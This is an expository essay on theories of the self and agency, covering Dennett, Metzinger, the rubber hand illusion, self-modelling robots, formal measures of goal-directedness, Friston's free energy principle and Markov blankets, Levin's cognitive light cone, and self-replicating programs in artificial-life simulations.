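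The psychologist Roy Baumeister took experiments on self-control as evidence for an executive self. People who had just done one task requiring self-control, such as suppressing thoughts of white bears, did worse at another, such as persisting with unsolvable anagrams. Both tasks seemed to draw on the same store of willpower. Chadha and Nichols reply that Veronika Job and colleagues found this effect only in people who believed that willpower runs out, and that other researchers have had difficulty reproducing it at all. Even if there were a common store, it wouldn't have to be a self, just as a battery can power two lamps without controlling which one is lit. But the alternative explanation, that the strongest desire wins, explains little unless we can measure a desire's strength before seeing which one wins.

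### A self like a centre of gravity

In *The Self as a Center of Narrative Gravity*, Dennett (1992) compares the self to an object's centre of gravity to show how a fiction can be useful. Engineers use the centre of gravity to predict whether a tilted jug will fall over, even though it is only a location, with no mass or colour. Dennett thinks a self is similarly abstract, a character at the centre of the stories that people tell to make sense of what a body does.

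Dennett imagines a computer that writes novels, one of which begins "Call me Gilbert". Gilbert is a fictional character, not a part of the computer. He then puts the computer inside a robot with wheels and a camera, and Gilbert's adventures start to match the robot's. When somebody locks the robot in a closet, Gilbert is locked in a closet in the story and calls for help. Knowing about Gilbert helps us predict what the robot will do, but the computer didn't need a Gilbert to write the story. If the processes that produce the story are simpler than the character, the explanation avoids the homunculus regress.

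Sebo (2013), in *The Self as a Center of Psychological Gravity*, thinks Dennett only partly realises the potential of comparing the self to a centre of gravity, and puts the centre in a person's psychology instead of in a narrative. That seems to be an improvement, because a man may tell everyone, including himself, that he is patient, when we could predict his behaviour better from his habits than from what he says.

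A centre of gravity doesn't push anything, but people's ideas of themselves seem to affect their behaviour. For example, someone who thinks she is bad at mathematics may not apply for a job that involves it. Dennett can say that her idea of herself affects her behaviour even though the self it represents does not. He doesn't consider the self an illusion, and in *Artifactual selves* (2016) he compares it to software and dollars, which are abstractions but depend on material things.

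### A model that people mistake for themselves

Thomas Metzinger gives the representation a larger role. In his theory, the brain builds a model of the whole organism, including its body, feelings and thoughts, within a model of the world. We don't notice that either is a model. When you look at a cup, you seem simply to see it, unaware of the processing in your brain that makes this possible. Metzinger calls this "transparency", because we look through the representation to what it represents. He says in *Precis of Being No One* that people in ordinary waking states can't realise that the content of their experience is representational. A lucid dreamer, by contrast, knows that the street she sees is part of a dream.

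According to Metzinger, the same thing happens with the model of the organism. The brain can't recognise it as a model, so the person seems to experience a self directly. He concludes that nobody has ever had or been a self. On his theory, the mistake requires only that other processes in the brain use the model's content without information about how the brain produced it, so no self has to exist to make it. Similarly, a navigation program can use a point on its map as the vehicle's position without representing the map as a map.

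Suppose you reach for a cup. On a widely held account of motor control, the model guides the movement in four steps:

1. The brain estimates where your hand is, using vision, signals from the muscles and joints, and its own recent commands.
2. It uses a model of the arm to predict where different commands would take the hand, and selects one that should bring it to the cup.
3. As it sends that command to the muscles, it uses a copy to predict what you will see and feel.
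4. It compares the prediction with what the senses report. It corrects the movement if they differ, and changes the model if they keep differing.

A thermostat compares a room's temperature with a setting, whereas a system with this kind of model can also compare the likely results of actions it hasn't taken. Its predictions also help it distinguish what it does from what happens to it. Sarah-Jayne Blakemore and her colleagues had people move a robot that stroked their palms. The strokes tickled less than when the experimenters controlled the robot, but delaying them by a fraction of a second made them more ticklish, presumably because they no longer matched the prediction.

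### The rubber hand

In 1998 Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen published an experiment that seemed to change people's models of their own bodies. Ten people each rested their left arm behind a screen and looked at a life-sized rubber hand on the table in front of them. For ten minutes an experimenter stroked the rubber hand and the hidden hand in time with small paintbrushes. People tended to report that they felt the touch where they saw the brush, and that the rubber hand seemed to be their own.

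In a second experiment, people closed their eyes and pointed with their right hand to where their left hand was. After the stroking, they pointed closer to the rubber hand than before, and the shift was larger in those who said the illusion had lasted longer. The usual interpretation is that the brain attributes the matching sight and touch to a single hand and revises its model to fit. The people knew that the hand was rubber, so their feeling of owning it didn't depend on what they believed about it.

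Later experiments have made this interpretation less certain. Marieke Rohde and her colleagues found in 2011 that the pointing could shift when people looked at the rubber hand without anyone stroking it, so the shift isn't a reliable measure of ownership. In 2020 Peter Lush described the procedure to people and asked what they would expect to feel. Their answers resembled what participants usually report, which suggests that expectations may produce some of the reports. He and his colleagues also found that people who respond more to hypnotic suggestion report a stronger illusion.

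Henrik Ehrsson and his colleagues replied that suggestible people also give higher ratings when the strokes are out of sync, so suggestibility doesn't explain why strokes in sync produce a stronger illusion. Lush's side can answer that people expect that difference too. The experiment still gives some reason to think people can feel ownership of something that isn't part of their body, but it is weaker evidence that matching sight and touch produces the feeling automatically.

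### Robots that learn their own bodies

Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson (2006) built a four-legged robot that had to work out its own shape. It had eight motorised joints, a sensor for the angle of each joint, and two sensors for how far its body tilted. Its program started with information about the robot's parts but not about how they fitted together. The robot made a movement and recorded how its body tilted, and the program then produced 15 models that might explain the result. Next, the program searched for a movement for which the models' predictions differed most, had the robot make it, and discarded or revised the models that predicted the result badly.

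After 16 movements, the program had joined the parts correctly in its model in 13 of 30 trials, compared with 7 or 8 when it chose the movements at random. It then tested ways of walking on its best model and used the most successful one. When the researchers removed part of a leg, the sensor readings no longer matched the predictions. The program revised its model to include a shorter leg and found a different gait that let the robot move forward again. The growing mismatch was enough to restart the search, so nothing in the robot had to recognise the injury as an injury.

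More recent robots have learned their shape from video. In 2022 Boyuan Chen and colleagues, including Lipson, surrounded a robot arm with five cameras and let it move at random for about three hours. They trained a neural network to predict, from the angles of the arm's joints, whether the arm would occupy any given point in the surrounding space. The model was accurate to about 1 per cent of the workspace. The robot could use it to plan a route around an obstacle by rejecting any position in which the model predicted that the arm would overlap the obstacle. In 2025 Yuhang Hu, Jiong Lin and Lipson described a method for learning a robot's shape and movement with a single ordinary camera.

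Also in 2025, Sizhe Lester Li and colleagues published a method that predicts how each visible point on a robot will move when its motor commands change. If Δu is a small change in the commands and Δp is the resulting movement of a point p, then

Δp ≈ J(p) × Δu,

where J(p) is a table of how far each motor moves that point. Suppose one unit from the first motor moves a fingertip 2 millimetres to the right, and one unit from the second moves it 1 millimetre up. To move it 4 millimetres right and 3 up, the program sends 2 units to the first motor and 3 to the second. The neural network learned these tables from two to three hours of random movement filmed by 12 cameras, and could then control the robot using one. It worked on a soft air-driven hand as well as a rigid one, whose joints it controlled to within 3 degrees.

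All these robots start as bounded systems and acquire a self-model that, unlike von Neumann's tape, can change when the body changes. But their purpose is still extrinsic, because engineers decided that the four-legged robot should walk and chose what it should model. The researchers also pointed the cameras at the robot, so the program didn't have to distinguish the robot from other moving things.

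### The circularity objection

J. G. Fichte raised a problem in the 1790s for anyone who explains self-consciousness as the result of a mind turning to look at itself. In a 1966 essay, Dieter Henrich argued that this was Fichte's original insight. For example, a woman might see someone in a shop window and realise that it is her own reflection because the figure is wearing a red hat. She can do this only if she already knows that she is wearing a red hat. If she knows that from a photograph, she must have known that the photograph was of her. Either the chain of identifications never ends, or she knows something about herself without having to identify anyone as herself.

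Fichte concluded that there must be an immediate self-awareness in which the one who is aware is also what they are aware of. Dan Zahavi has developed a related view, that every experience involves some awareness of it as one's own, before anyone reflects on it. You don't first notice a headache and then work out whose it is. If he is right, a self-model can't be the source of self-consciousness. A brain could contain a perfect model of its own organism, but the organism couldn't recognise it as a model of itself unless it was already acquainted with itself.

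John Perry showed in 1979 that this also matters for action. He once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack so that he could tell them they were making a mess. Eventually he realised that he was the shopper, and he stopped to straighten the sack in his own trolley. Before that he could have believed that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, or even that John Perry was, if he had forgotten his name. Neither belief would have made him look in his trolley. He had to think "I am making a mess", and no description in place of "I" would explain what he did. Perry therefore called the word an essential indexical. (An indexical is a word such as "I", "here" or "now", whose reference depends on who uses it, where and when.)

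The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker similarly argued in 1998 that the first-person perspective is a test for naturalism, at least the kind that aims to account for everything in terms the natural sciences accept. She later said Metzinger had taken up this challenge.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever deny that indexicals such as "I" are essential to action. Maithani, in *How a Buddha Acts*, explains their view with a man called Suhesh, who hears that a hungry leopard is loose in the park. On the usual view, believing that Suhesh is in danger won't make him run unless he also believes that he himself is in danger. Cappelen and Dever suggest that each agent has an inventory of actions it can perform, and acts when an intention matches one of them. Suhesh can move only Suhesh's legs, so an intention that Suhesh leave the park can set them moving without a thought about "me". Maithani thinks Buddhists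 could use this idea to explain actions without an "I".

This seems incomplete as an answer to Perry, who could control his own legs and hands all along. His belief about the untidy shopper didn't move them until it was connected to the information he used to control them. But that connection may not depend on the word "I". In later work, Perry suggested that each of us has a mental file for information we get in ways that normally tell us about ourselves, such as feeling an itch. The file also directs actions that normally affect ourselves, such as scratching. When Perry realised that he was the shopper, the information about the sugar went into this file and he reached for the sack.

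The same idea provides a reply to Fichte. A model is "mine" if it gets information from a certain body and steers that body, and nothing has to recognise it as mine. Suppose someone built a second robot exactly like Bongard's and connected the first robot's program to the second robot's sensors and motors. The program would now model and control the second robot, even if none of its numbers changed. It would not need to identify which robot was itself, because its readings would come from only one body and its commands would go only to that body.

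Zahavi can accept much of this, since he also thinks the most basic self-awareness doesn't involve recognition. But he would deny that a causal connection amounts to awareness. The connection seems to be enough to explain how Perry came to straighten the sack, and it assumes no self beyond a bounded system. It also explains why a woman who recognises her reflection can straighten her own hat, but not why seeing the hat feels like anything to her.

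### Why anyone feels anything

Bongard's robot uses a self-model to steer its body, and it can't recognise the model as a model. Yet hardly anyone thinks losing part of a leg hurt it. So using a self-model without recognising it as one doesn't seem to be enough for experience. In his précis, Metzinger sets two further conditions for the simplest kind of consciousness. The system's model of reality must be coherent and global, and it must present the world as existing now. These conditions exclude Bongard's robot, which models little besides its own body. But an engineer could presumably build a robot with a broader model that distinguished the present from the past, and we could still ask whether it felt anything.

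Zahavi objects to Metzinger's claim that there are no selves, arguing that an experience of being someone is still an experience for someone. Part of this disagreement is about the word "self". Metzinger denies that a lasting thing exists inside the person, and Zahavi doesn't claim that one does. Zahavi uses "minimal self" to mean the way an experience is present to the person who has it. Metzinger doesn't deny that people have experiences, so he still has to explain how those experiences are present to them.

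Dennett thinks that if we can explain why people think and say they have private feelings, and everything else they do because of them, there is no further fact about those feelings to explain. His opponents reply that this explains why a woman with a burnt hand pulls it away and says "My hand hurts", but not why it hurts.

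## Measuring where an agent begins and what it aims at (2006 onwards)

Dennett treats goals much as he treats feelings. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987) he argued that having beliefs and desires is just being a system that we can reliably predict by treating it as a rational agent. In 2006 the neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed a mathematical principle according to which anything that lasts behaves as if it were predicting its surroundings. He first applied it only to brains. Other researchers have since defined goal-directedness and self-maintenance as calculable quantities. To use most of these measures, someone must first specify the system, so the measures may not explain what makes it one system.

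### When it helps to assume a goal

Dennett compared three ways of predicting a chess computer's next move. We could work through the physics of its circuits, assume it will work as designed, or ask which move would be best for a player who wanted to win. Only the last is practical when the program is complicated. The same method is useless for a lectern. We already know that it won't move, so saying that it wants to stay where it is and believes that keeping still is the best way to do so doesn't improve our prediction.

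Although this seems to make having a goal depend on who is predicting, how well a goal predicts someone's behaviour is a fact about the behaviour, even if observers differ in which patterns they need. Dennett imagined Martians who could predict everything people do from the motions of particles, without needing to attribute beliefs and desires. They could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he ordered 500 shares. But he could have placed the same order by telephone or by letter, and Dennett argued, rightly it seems, that Martians who saw only particles would miss what these cases have in common. We still need to know how much better the predictions must be, and what they should be compared with.

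MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare the predictions with random guessing. Suppose a mouse can tell whether some cheese is to its left or its right, and runs towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The method starts from the hypothesis that the mouse's behaviour depends on whether it gets the cheese. It considers imaginary mice at every level of success, from always finding the cheese to always missing it, and makes each one otherwise as random as possible. It then picks the imaginary mouse that best predicts the real one, and averages the logarithm of the probability that this model gives to what the real mouse does. The score is the improvement over guessing left or right with equal probability:

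score = (0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

A mouse that always ran to the cheese would score 0.69, the highest possible with two options, and one that ran at random would score 0. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, since it could hardly be so consistent by accident. MacDermott and colleagues treat the score as evidence that a system is pursuing something. In a small simulated world, the score for reaching a target area fell as they enlarged the area, because more ways of behaving would have succeeded anyway.

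To use this measure, the researcher has to set the system's boundary by listing the variables and choosing which are the system's decisions and which might be its targets. These choices strongly affect the score. If the target is the system's own output, any system that behaves without randomness gets the highest score, so a clock would count as perfectly directed at moving its hands exactly as it does. If the researcher leaves out the location of the cheese, a mouse that is pursuing it may look aimless.

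### Changing what an action does

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change how it acts if its actions had different effects. This definition distinguishes trying from luck. A rock that happens to be the right size can block a pipe, but it isn't trying to, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse on ice, with a square to its left and another to its right. There is cheese in the right-hand square nine times in ten, and in the left-hand square otherwise. A quarter of the time, the mouse slips and ends up in the square it wasn't trying to reach, so if it tries to go right, it gets the cheese 70 per cent of the time. Now suppose the experimenters make the ice so slippery that the mouse ends up in the other square three times in four. It will then get the cheese 70 per cent of the time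 by trying to go left. The mouse is an agent if it switches to trying to go left once it has had the chance to learn about the new ice.

A second experiment tests whether the mouse wants to be on the right for its own sake by breaking the connection between where the mouse ends up and whether it gets cheese. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only because it led to cheese.

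This is close to Fulda's condition that a system with a goal would have done something else if the goal had required it, but Kenton and colleagues turn it into a procedure. They prove that the procedure identifies the right decisions and goals if the agents always choose their best option and the experimenters can make the necessary changes. The definition requires only that the mouse be a system whose behaviour changes in a certain way, and it doesn't mention an inner subject.

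A thermostat fails the test because it would go on switching on a heater when the room is cold, even if someone had converted the heater into a cooler. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most programs trained by reinforcement learning. The training process generally passes the test, but the finished program doesn't because its way of responding is fixed once training is over.

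Adler's mutant bacteria also fail the test, since they keep swimming towards galactose that they can't digest. Their lineage might adapt, because natural selection would favour descendants that stopped wasting the energy. The simulated bacterium that steers by its own metabolism would pass without evolving, since it would stop approaching a substance that no longer fed it. The test therefore distinguishes a system that can correct its own behaviour from one that something else has to correct. A measure of predictive success can't do this if both systems currently behave the same way.

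This test also starts from a boundary that someone has drawn. Kenton and colleagues accept that a variable counts as a decision or a goal only relative to the other variables in the model. If the researchers left the cheese out of the model, the mouse would appear to want a particular position for its own sake.

### Friston's free energy principle

Friston's principle seems to offer a way of finding the boundary. It relies on the idea of a Markov blanket, a set of states that separates what is inside a system from what is outside it. Once we know the state of the blanket, knowing about the outside tells us nothing more about the inside:

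p(inside, outside | blanket) = p(inside | blanket) × p(outside | blanket).

*The inner screen model of consciousness* (2023) explains that the blanket divides into sensory and active states. In a bacterium, the receptors could be sensory states and the motors active ones. Sugar outside the cell affects the chemistry inside through the receptors, and that chemistry affects the cell's surroundings through the motors.

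The next step concerns anything that lasts. A cell that persists keeps returning to a small range of the states its molecules could be in, so the states in which we find it are mostly ones that are probable for a cell of that kind. The improbability of what a system senses is its surprisal, −ln p(o), where o is what the system senses. Systems that persist must keep surprisal low on average. They can't usually calculate it, because that would mean considering every possible cause of what they sense, but they can keep down a quantity that is never smaller. This is the variational free energy:

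F = sum over s of q(s) × ln [q(s) / p(s, o)].

Here s is a possible state of the surroundings, q(s) is the probability that the system's internal state in effect assigns to s, and p(s, o) is the probability, under the system's model, that s and o occur together. F equals the surprisal plus a penalty for how much q differs from the best estimate the model allows.

Suppose a cell is either near food or far from it and has one receptor. Its model says that it is near food 80 per cent of the time, and that the receptor is on 90 per cent of the time near food and 10 per cent of the time elsewhere. Multiplying these gives the probability of each combination:

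| | Receptor on | Receptor off |
|---|---|---|
| Near food | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Far from food | 0.02 | 0.18 |

The receptor is off. If the cell's internal state still gives a probability of 0.8 to being near food, then

F = 0.8 × ln (0.8 / 0.08) + 0.2 × ln (0.2 / 0.18) = 1.86.

The best estimate is now 0.08 / 0.26, or about 0.31. If the internal state changes to match it, F falls to 1.35. This is the surprisal of the receptor being off, so changing the estimate further cannot lower F. But the cell can also swim, and F falls to 0.30 if it reaches food, the receptor switches on and the estimate rises to 0.97. On Friston's account, perception lowers free energy by improving the estimate, and action lowers it by changing what the system senses.

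The model's 80 per cent functions as a desire in this example. If we change only that figure, to 20 per cent, the cell has the lowest free energy when its receptor is off, and it should swim away from food. So the explanation of the cell's goal depends on where the 80 per cent comes from. Friston says it reflects the states that cells of this kind typically occupy. Critics asked why an animal that avoids surprise doesn't settle down in a dark, empty room, and Friston and others replied that a starving animal in a dark room is in a very surprising state for an animal of its kind. This deals with the dark room but not with chronic high blood pressure, which is typical of the patient who has it. To say that this pressure is wrong for him, we have to compare him with other people, and then the standard depends on whom we include.

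It is also unclear how much it means to say that a system lowers its free energy. *The inner screen model of consciousness* compares the free energy principle to the principle of least action in physics, and says we can use it to understand any physical thing as modelling its surroundings. A stone would then model the hillside, so modelling in this weak sense can't be what distinguishes agents. Beni and Friston (2024), in *Carving teleology at its joints*, accept that an extra condition is needed. They write that "you and I can have 'goals', but the weather cannot". Weather and evolution lower free energy only as they go along, whereas systems with goals also model what would happen if they acted in different ways, and choose actions with low expected free energy.

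### Whether the blanket is really there

Suppose rain gets into a house only through a hole in the roof. Once we know how much water has come through the hole, we learn nothing more about how wet the carpet is from knowing how hard it rained. The water coming through the hole is therefore a Markov blanket between the carpet and the rain, but nobody would conclude that the carpet is an individual that senses the weather.

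Jelle Bruineberg and three colleagues raised a problem of this kind in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*. The computer scientist Judea Pearl had introduced Markov blankets to show which variables one can ignore when reasoning about a statistical model. Bruineberg and colleagues call these "Pearl blankets", and they call supposed boundaries between real things "Friston blankets". They argue that the mathematics of Pearl blankets can't establish that Friston blankets exist. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, agree that it is dangerous to use a blanket in a model to justify a claim about what exists.

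*The empire strikes back* (2021) defends Friston with two replies. The first is that both blankets are the same mathematical idea, applied in one case to fixed statistical relationships and in the other to systems that change over time. That may be true, but it doesn't tell us which of a system's many blankets is the edge of an individual. The second is that the free energy principle can be a useful way to model things without claiming that the blankets are real boundaries. This avoids the objection by giving up the claim that made the principle seem to explain where an agent begins. A biologist can describe a bacterium's membrane as a blanket, but the biologist had already chosen that boundary by deciding to study the bacterium.

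There is also doubt about whether cells have such blankets at all. Friston's argument assumed that they arise, under some conditions, when the inside and outside of a system affect each other only through what lies between them. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) tests this in two standard models of systems that, like living things, are far from equilibrium, and finds that this kind of separation doesn't guarantee a blanket. One reason is that the inside and the outside can both carry traces of what the membrane did a minute ago. The membrane's present state may no longer show what it did, so knowing that state isn't enough to make the inside and outside independent. (Some versions of the theory define blankets over whole histories, and the test doesn't cover them.)

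The philosopher Kathryn Nave objects that the free energy principle doesn't capture what living systems have to do to persist. *A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) draws on her work to argue that a free-energy description can't by itself identify the systems that produce their own boundaries. Pendulums, power grids and candles may all fit a statistical description of a stable state, but only an organism has to keep making the parts that hold it in that state. The paper proposes finding the boundary by closure of constraints and using Markov blankets afterwards, only as a modelling tool.

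Defenders of the principle can point to Beni and Friston's extra condition, which excludes pendulums because they don't model the results of actions they haven't taken. But this condition concerns planning rather than self-maintenance. A chess program models the results of many possible moves but makes none of its own parts, while a bacterium constantly rebuilds itself and probably has no model of what would happen if it swam somewhere else. Nave's objection therefore seems to stand against the principle as a theory of self-maintenance, though not against using it to study how animals plan.

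### Information that a system needs to survive

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, start from what a system would lose if it had less information about its surroundings. A bird that has hidden food in a forest has information in its brain about where the food is. If we moved such birds at random between forests, their memories would no longer match their surroundings, and more of them would starve. If we moved rocks between fields in the same way, they would last as long as before. So would hurricanes, at least for the next hour, if we moved them between equally warm seas. A hurricane needs a constant flow of energy to exist, like a candle flame, but its survival depends little on information about where it is.

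Information theory measures, in bits, how closely one thing's state matches another's, whether or not the match is useful. Kolchinsky and Wolpert scramble part of the information a system has about its environment and calculate how well the system then survives. They look for the scrambling that removes the most information without affecting survival. The system needs the information that remains, and they call it semantic information because they think it is what has meaning for the system.

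In one simulation, an agent starts in the middle of a row of five places, and food is equally likely to be at any of them. The agent knows exactly where the food is, which takes log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. But it can eat food one place away without moving, so it survives equally well whether the food is at place 2, 3 or 4. It only needs to know whether the food is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. These have probabilities of 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5, and telling them apart takes about 1.37 bits. The other 0.95 bits make no difference to the agent's survival.

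*Semantic Information in a model of Resource Gathering Agents* (2023) finds a similar pattern in simulated foragers. Making their sensors less accurate has little effect on their lifespan until accuracy falls to a threshold, below which each further loss shortens their lives.

The measure allows for mistakes. A mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it would live longer if we scrambled its information, so that information has negative value. The measure also needs no evolutionary history, so Swampman's knowledge of where his kitchen is would count from his first day. But a male antechinus's knowledge of where the females are shortens his life, so the measure gives it negative value too. The measure assumes that survival is the goal, and it can't explain why an animal would have any other goal.

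Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that the scientist has to choose how to measure survival. They mainly use low entropy, which roughly means that the system is likely to be in a narrow range of states. This is a reasonable choice because disorder tends to kill organisms. But they note that a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy, so by this measure alone, a person who turned into a rhinoceros would count as having survived.

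The scientist also has to separate the system from its environment. Kolchinsky and Wolpert mention people with diabetes who wear a device that measures their blood sugar and releases insulin. The information that keeps the person's body alive is in the environment if the system is only the body, but inside the system if the device is counted as part of it.

They suggest instead searching for the division that gives the most semantic information, which could detect agents automatically. Among these measures, this is the clearest proposal for finding a boundary without being given one. The search would be hard to carry out, because even a hundred variables can be divided into a system and an environment in about 10³⁰ ways. We also don't know whether the best division would fall at the bird's skin or would include its nest or its flock. The search starts from a list of variables and a definition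 of survival, but neither has to mention an agent, so the proposal at least isn't circular.

### How far a self's goals reach

The developmental biologist Michael Levin proposed in 2019 that we define a self by the size of the goals it can pursue. A bacterium's goals concern nearby sugar over the next few seconds. A dog's goals cover a larger area and a longer period, and a person may work for something that will happen on another continent after her death. Levin plots these limits in space and time and calls the result a cognitive light cone, after the diagrams physicists use to show which events can affect one another.

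Levin applies the idea to groups of cells as well as to animals. A salamander's cells will rebuild a lost leg and stop when it is complete, although no individual cell needs one. He thinks cells can pursue such large goals together because they exchange electrical and chemical signals, partly through channels called gap junctions. He regards cancer as the reverse: cells lose contact with their neighbours and return to the small goals of single-celled life, treating the rest of the body as their environment.

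Some of his evidence comes from flatworms, which can regrow a whole body from a piece. In 2010 Néstor Oviedo, Levin and their colleagues cut off worms' heads and tails and briefly treated the middle pieces with a chemical that blocks gap junctions. Some pieces grew a head at each end. When the researchers cut these worms again weeks later, in plain water, the worms regrew two heads, although nobody had changed their DNA. This suggests that signals among the cells help determine the shape they rebuild. The result is weaker evidence that the cells together have a goal, since a lasting change in a feedback mechanism would produce the same outcome.

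Beni and Friston think Levin blurs an important difference, because cells that organise themselves into an organ don't seem to have the same kind of agency as a whole animal. Levin can reply that the difference is one of degree.

A more basic problem is knowing whose goals we are measuring. If we group the salamander's cells together because they share the goal of rebuilding the leg, and attribute that goal to them because they are a group, we have explained neither the group nor the goal. Levin can avoid this circularity by experiment. A biologist can disturb the leg as it grows, see which cells respond in a way that restores its shape, and only then treat those cells as a group. That would find a boundary for one activity. But we can't tell where a self ends from how far its goals reach, since a woman can want to save a forest without the forest being part of her.

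### Choosing a frame of reference

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* argues that no measure could avoid such choices. It takes four conditions for agency, based on those of Barandiaran and colleagues, and claims that each one depends on a commitment that the system itself doesn't settle:

- **A boundary.** The physicist Niels Bohr pointed out that a stick in someone's hand can count as part of the person or as part of what the person is exploring.
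- **Being the source of one's actions.** A wrecking ball, and not the wall, seems to be the source of the wall's fall. But Kenton and colleagues' test can find an agent with one choice of variables and none with another.
- **A goal.** A broken thermostat that always calls for 20 degrees behaves just as it would if its only goal were to call for 20 degrees. In reinforcement learning, any behaviour at all is consistent with a reward that is always zero, because every action is then equally good.
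- **Adapting to circumstances.** A program that always gives the same response to the same input is adapting if we count every change in its output, and isn't if we count only changes in how it responds.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* calls a set of these choices a reference frame and describes the choices as arbitrary. The examples show that we have to make these choices, but "arbitrary" seems too strong for some of them. If someone changes the temperature in the room, a working thermostat's output changes and a broken one's doesn't, whatever goals we attribute to them. The paper itself mentions that one might prefer frames that predict or explain more, as Dennett would.

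In physics, a passenger walking along a train has one speed relative to the train and another relative to the track. We can calculate either from the other, and observers in every frame agree about whether the passenger reaches the dining car. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* gives no rule for converting between frames and no list of facts on which all frames agree, and it leaves a precise definition of a frame to later work. Without these, we can't tell whether agency is like speed, which is real but relative, or more like being a weed, which depends on what a gardener wants.

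A bacterium makes its membrane and dies without it, which is a good reason to draw its boundary there. A learning program's boundary is harder to place. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* describes a program that uses a neural network and a source of random numbers, and we could draw the boundary around all of this or only around the network's last few layers. The program doesn't produce or repair any of these parts, so its own activity gives us much less reason to prefer one boundary to another.

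## Self-copying programs and the dispute over computation (1990 onwards)

In 1990 the American biologist Thomas Ray filled a block of computer memory with programs that copied themselves. He wrote the first of them by hand, in 80 instructions, and called it the ancestor. It measured its own length, reserved a space of that size nearby and copied itself there one instruction at a time. Ray set the programs no task. His system, Tierra, gave every program a share of the processor's time, deleted programs, mostly old ones, when memory ran short, and occasionally changed an instruction at random.

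Programs of only 45 instructions soon appeared. They had lost the ancestor's copying code but could run a neighbour's, so Ray called them parasites. They took less time to copy than their hosts, and they multiplied until hosts became scarce. Later programs resisted the parasites, or captured a parasite's processor time and used it to copy themselves. Nobody planned any of this, but a selectionist could still say that a parasite's way of finding its neighbour's code has a function, because earlier parasites reproduced by doing the same thing.

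But Tierra can't explain how copying begins, because Ray supplied the first copier, just as von Neumann designed his constructor.

### Copying from random bytes

In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues started without an ancestor. Their simulation, which they call a primordial soup, begins with 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each. In each round, or epoch, the computer pairs programs at random, joins each pair end to end, runs the result as a single program for up to 8,192 steps and cuts it in half again. It never scores, adds or removes programs. A program changes only when it overwrites itself, its partner overwrites it, or a rare mutation alters a byte.

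The programs use a version of Brainfuck, a deliberately minimal programming language. A byte has 256 possible values, and only ten of these are commands, so a random program contains two or three commands on average. Two markers, called heads, point to positions in the joined pair. The commands move a head one position, increase or decrease a byte by 1, copy a byte from one head's position to the other's, and mark the start and end of a loop.

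One replicator that arose in the soup depends on a loop of five commands, which does the following:

1. Move the writing head one place to the left.
2. Copy the byte under the reading head to the place under the writing head.
3. Move the reading head one place to the right.
4. Go back to step 1, unless the reading head is on a zero.

Both heads start at the first byte of the pair. The writing head moves left, which takes it round to the last byte, so the loop copies the program into its partner backwards. This replicator is a palindrome, so after 64 iterations the partner is a second copy. The loop doesn't check what it is copying, so it would copy other bytes in the same way.

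Whenever a copy comes first in a pair, it can turn its partner into another copy. If every copy did this in every epoch, a single replicator would fill the soup in 17 epochs, because 17 doublings produce 131,072 copies. In practice, a replicator comes second about half the time, and its partner's code may then destroy it.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues traced the origin of replicators by giving every byte a unique tag that stayed with it when a program copied it. In one run, bytes copied from one program into another completed the first replicator around epoch 2,355. This replicator couldn't handle zeros, which then spread through the soup until a different family of replicators took over.

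The tags also reveal a takeover. The soup starts with about 8 million of them, and accidental overwriting gradually reduces this to about 3 million. When a replicator takes over, the number suddenly drops much further, because most of the bytes now descend from a few. The second sign is a measure called high-order entropy:

high-order entropy = entropy of the individual bytes − compressed size per byte.

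In a soup of random bytes, each byte carries 8 bits of entropy and compression can't shrink the data, so the measure is 8 − 8 = 0. If the soup is filled with copies of one program made of 64 different bytes, the entropy is 6 bits per byte, but the soup compresses to almost nothing, so the measure is close to 6.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues saw such a change within 16,000 epochs in 40 per cent of 1,000 runs. Turning off mutation made little difference. Within 128 epochs, only 3 in 1,000 runs changed, although a hand-written replicator placed in the soup took over in that time in 22 per cent of runs. They concluded that most replicators come from programs modifying themselves and one another, not from a lucky start or mutation.

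Replicators also arose in other languages. In a version of Forth, they took over almost every run within 1,000 epochs, but a single one-byte command in that language can copy itself into the partner program, which makes replicators easy to form. In SUBLEQ, which has only one instruction, no replicator appeared even after billions of executions. The shortest one the researchers could write by hand took 60 bytes. They then designed a variant of SUBLEQ in which 25 bytes were enough, but still none appeared, though hand-written replicators spread readily in both versions. The researchers suspect that length is an important part of the reason, because 25 suitable bytes are much less likely to come together by chance than a handful.

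SUBLEQ can express any computation, so the power to compute doesn't guarantee that copying will arise. Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025) argue in *Self-replication and Computational Universality* that it doesn't even guarantee that copying is possible. They designed a row of squares on which moving heads can carry out any computation. Each head marks the squares it leaves, and a head that meets another's marks stops at once. Since no head can pass anything on to another, no pattern can keep producing active copies of itself. Kleene's theorem implies that a program on this row could presumably still print its own text, but it couldn't turn that text into a second working machine.

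### Finding a replicator and filling the soup

The 2024 experiments detected a replicator only after it had spread. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), two of whom had also worked on the 2024 paper, tested programs directly. Their test runs a program next to random bytes, then runs whatever it has written next to fresh random bytes, and continues for five generations. It does this nine times and checks whether most of the program's bytes reliably survive.

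With this test, they could compare the soup with generating programs at random. The table gives the average number of programs they tested before finding the first replicator.

| Source of the programs | Programs tested |
|---|---|
| Soup of interacting programs | 5 million |
| Random bytes, every value equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes, in the proportions that the soup tends to write | 1.7 million |
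| Random bytes, with commands making up about half | 0.45 million |
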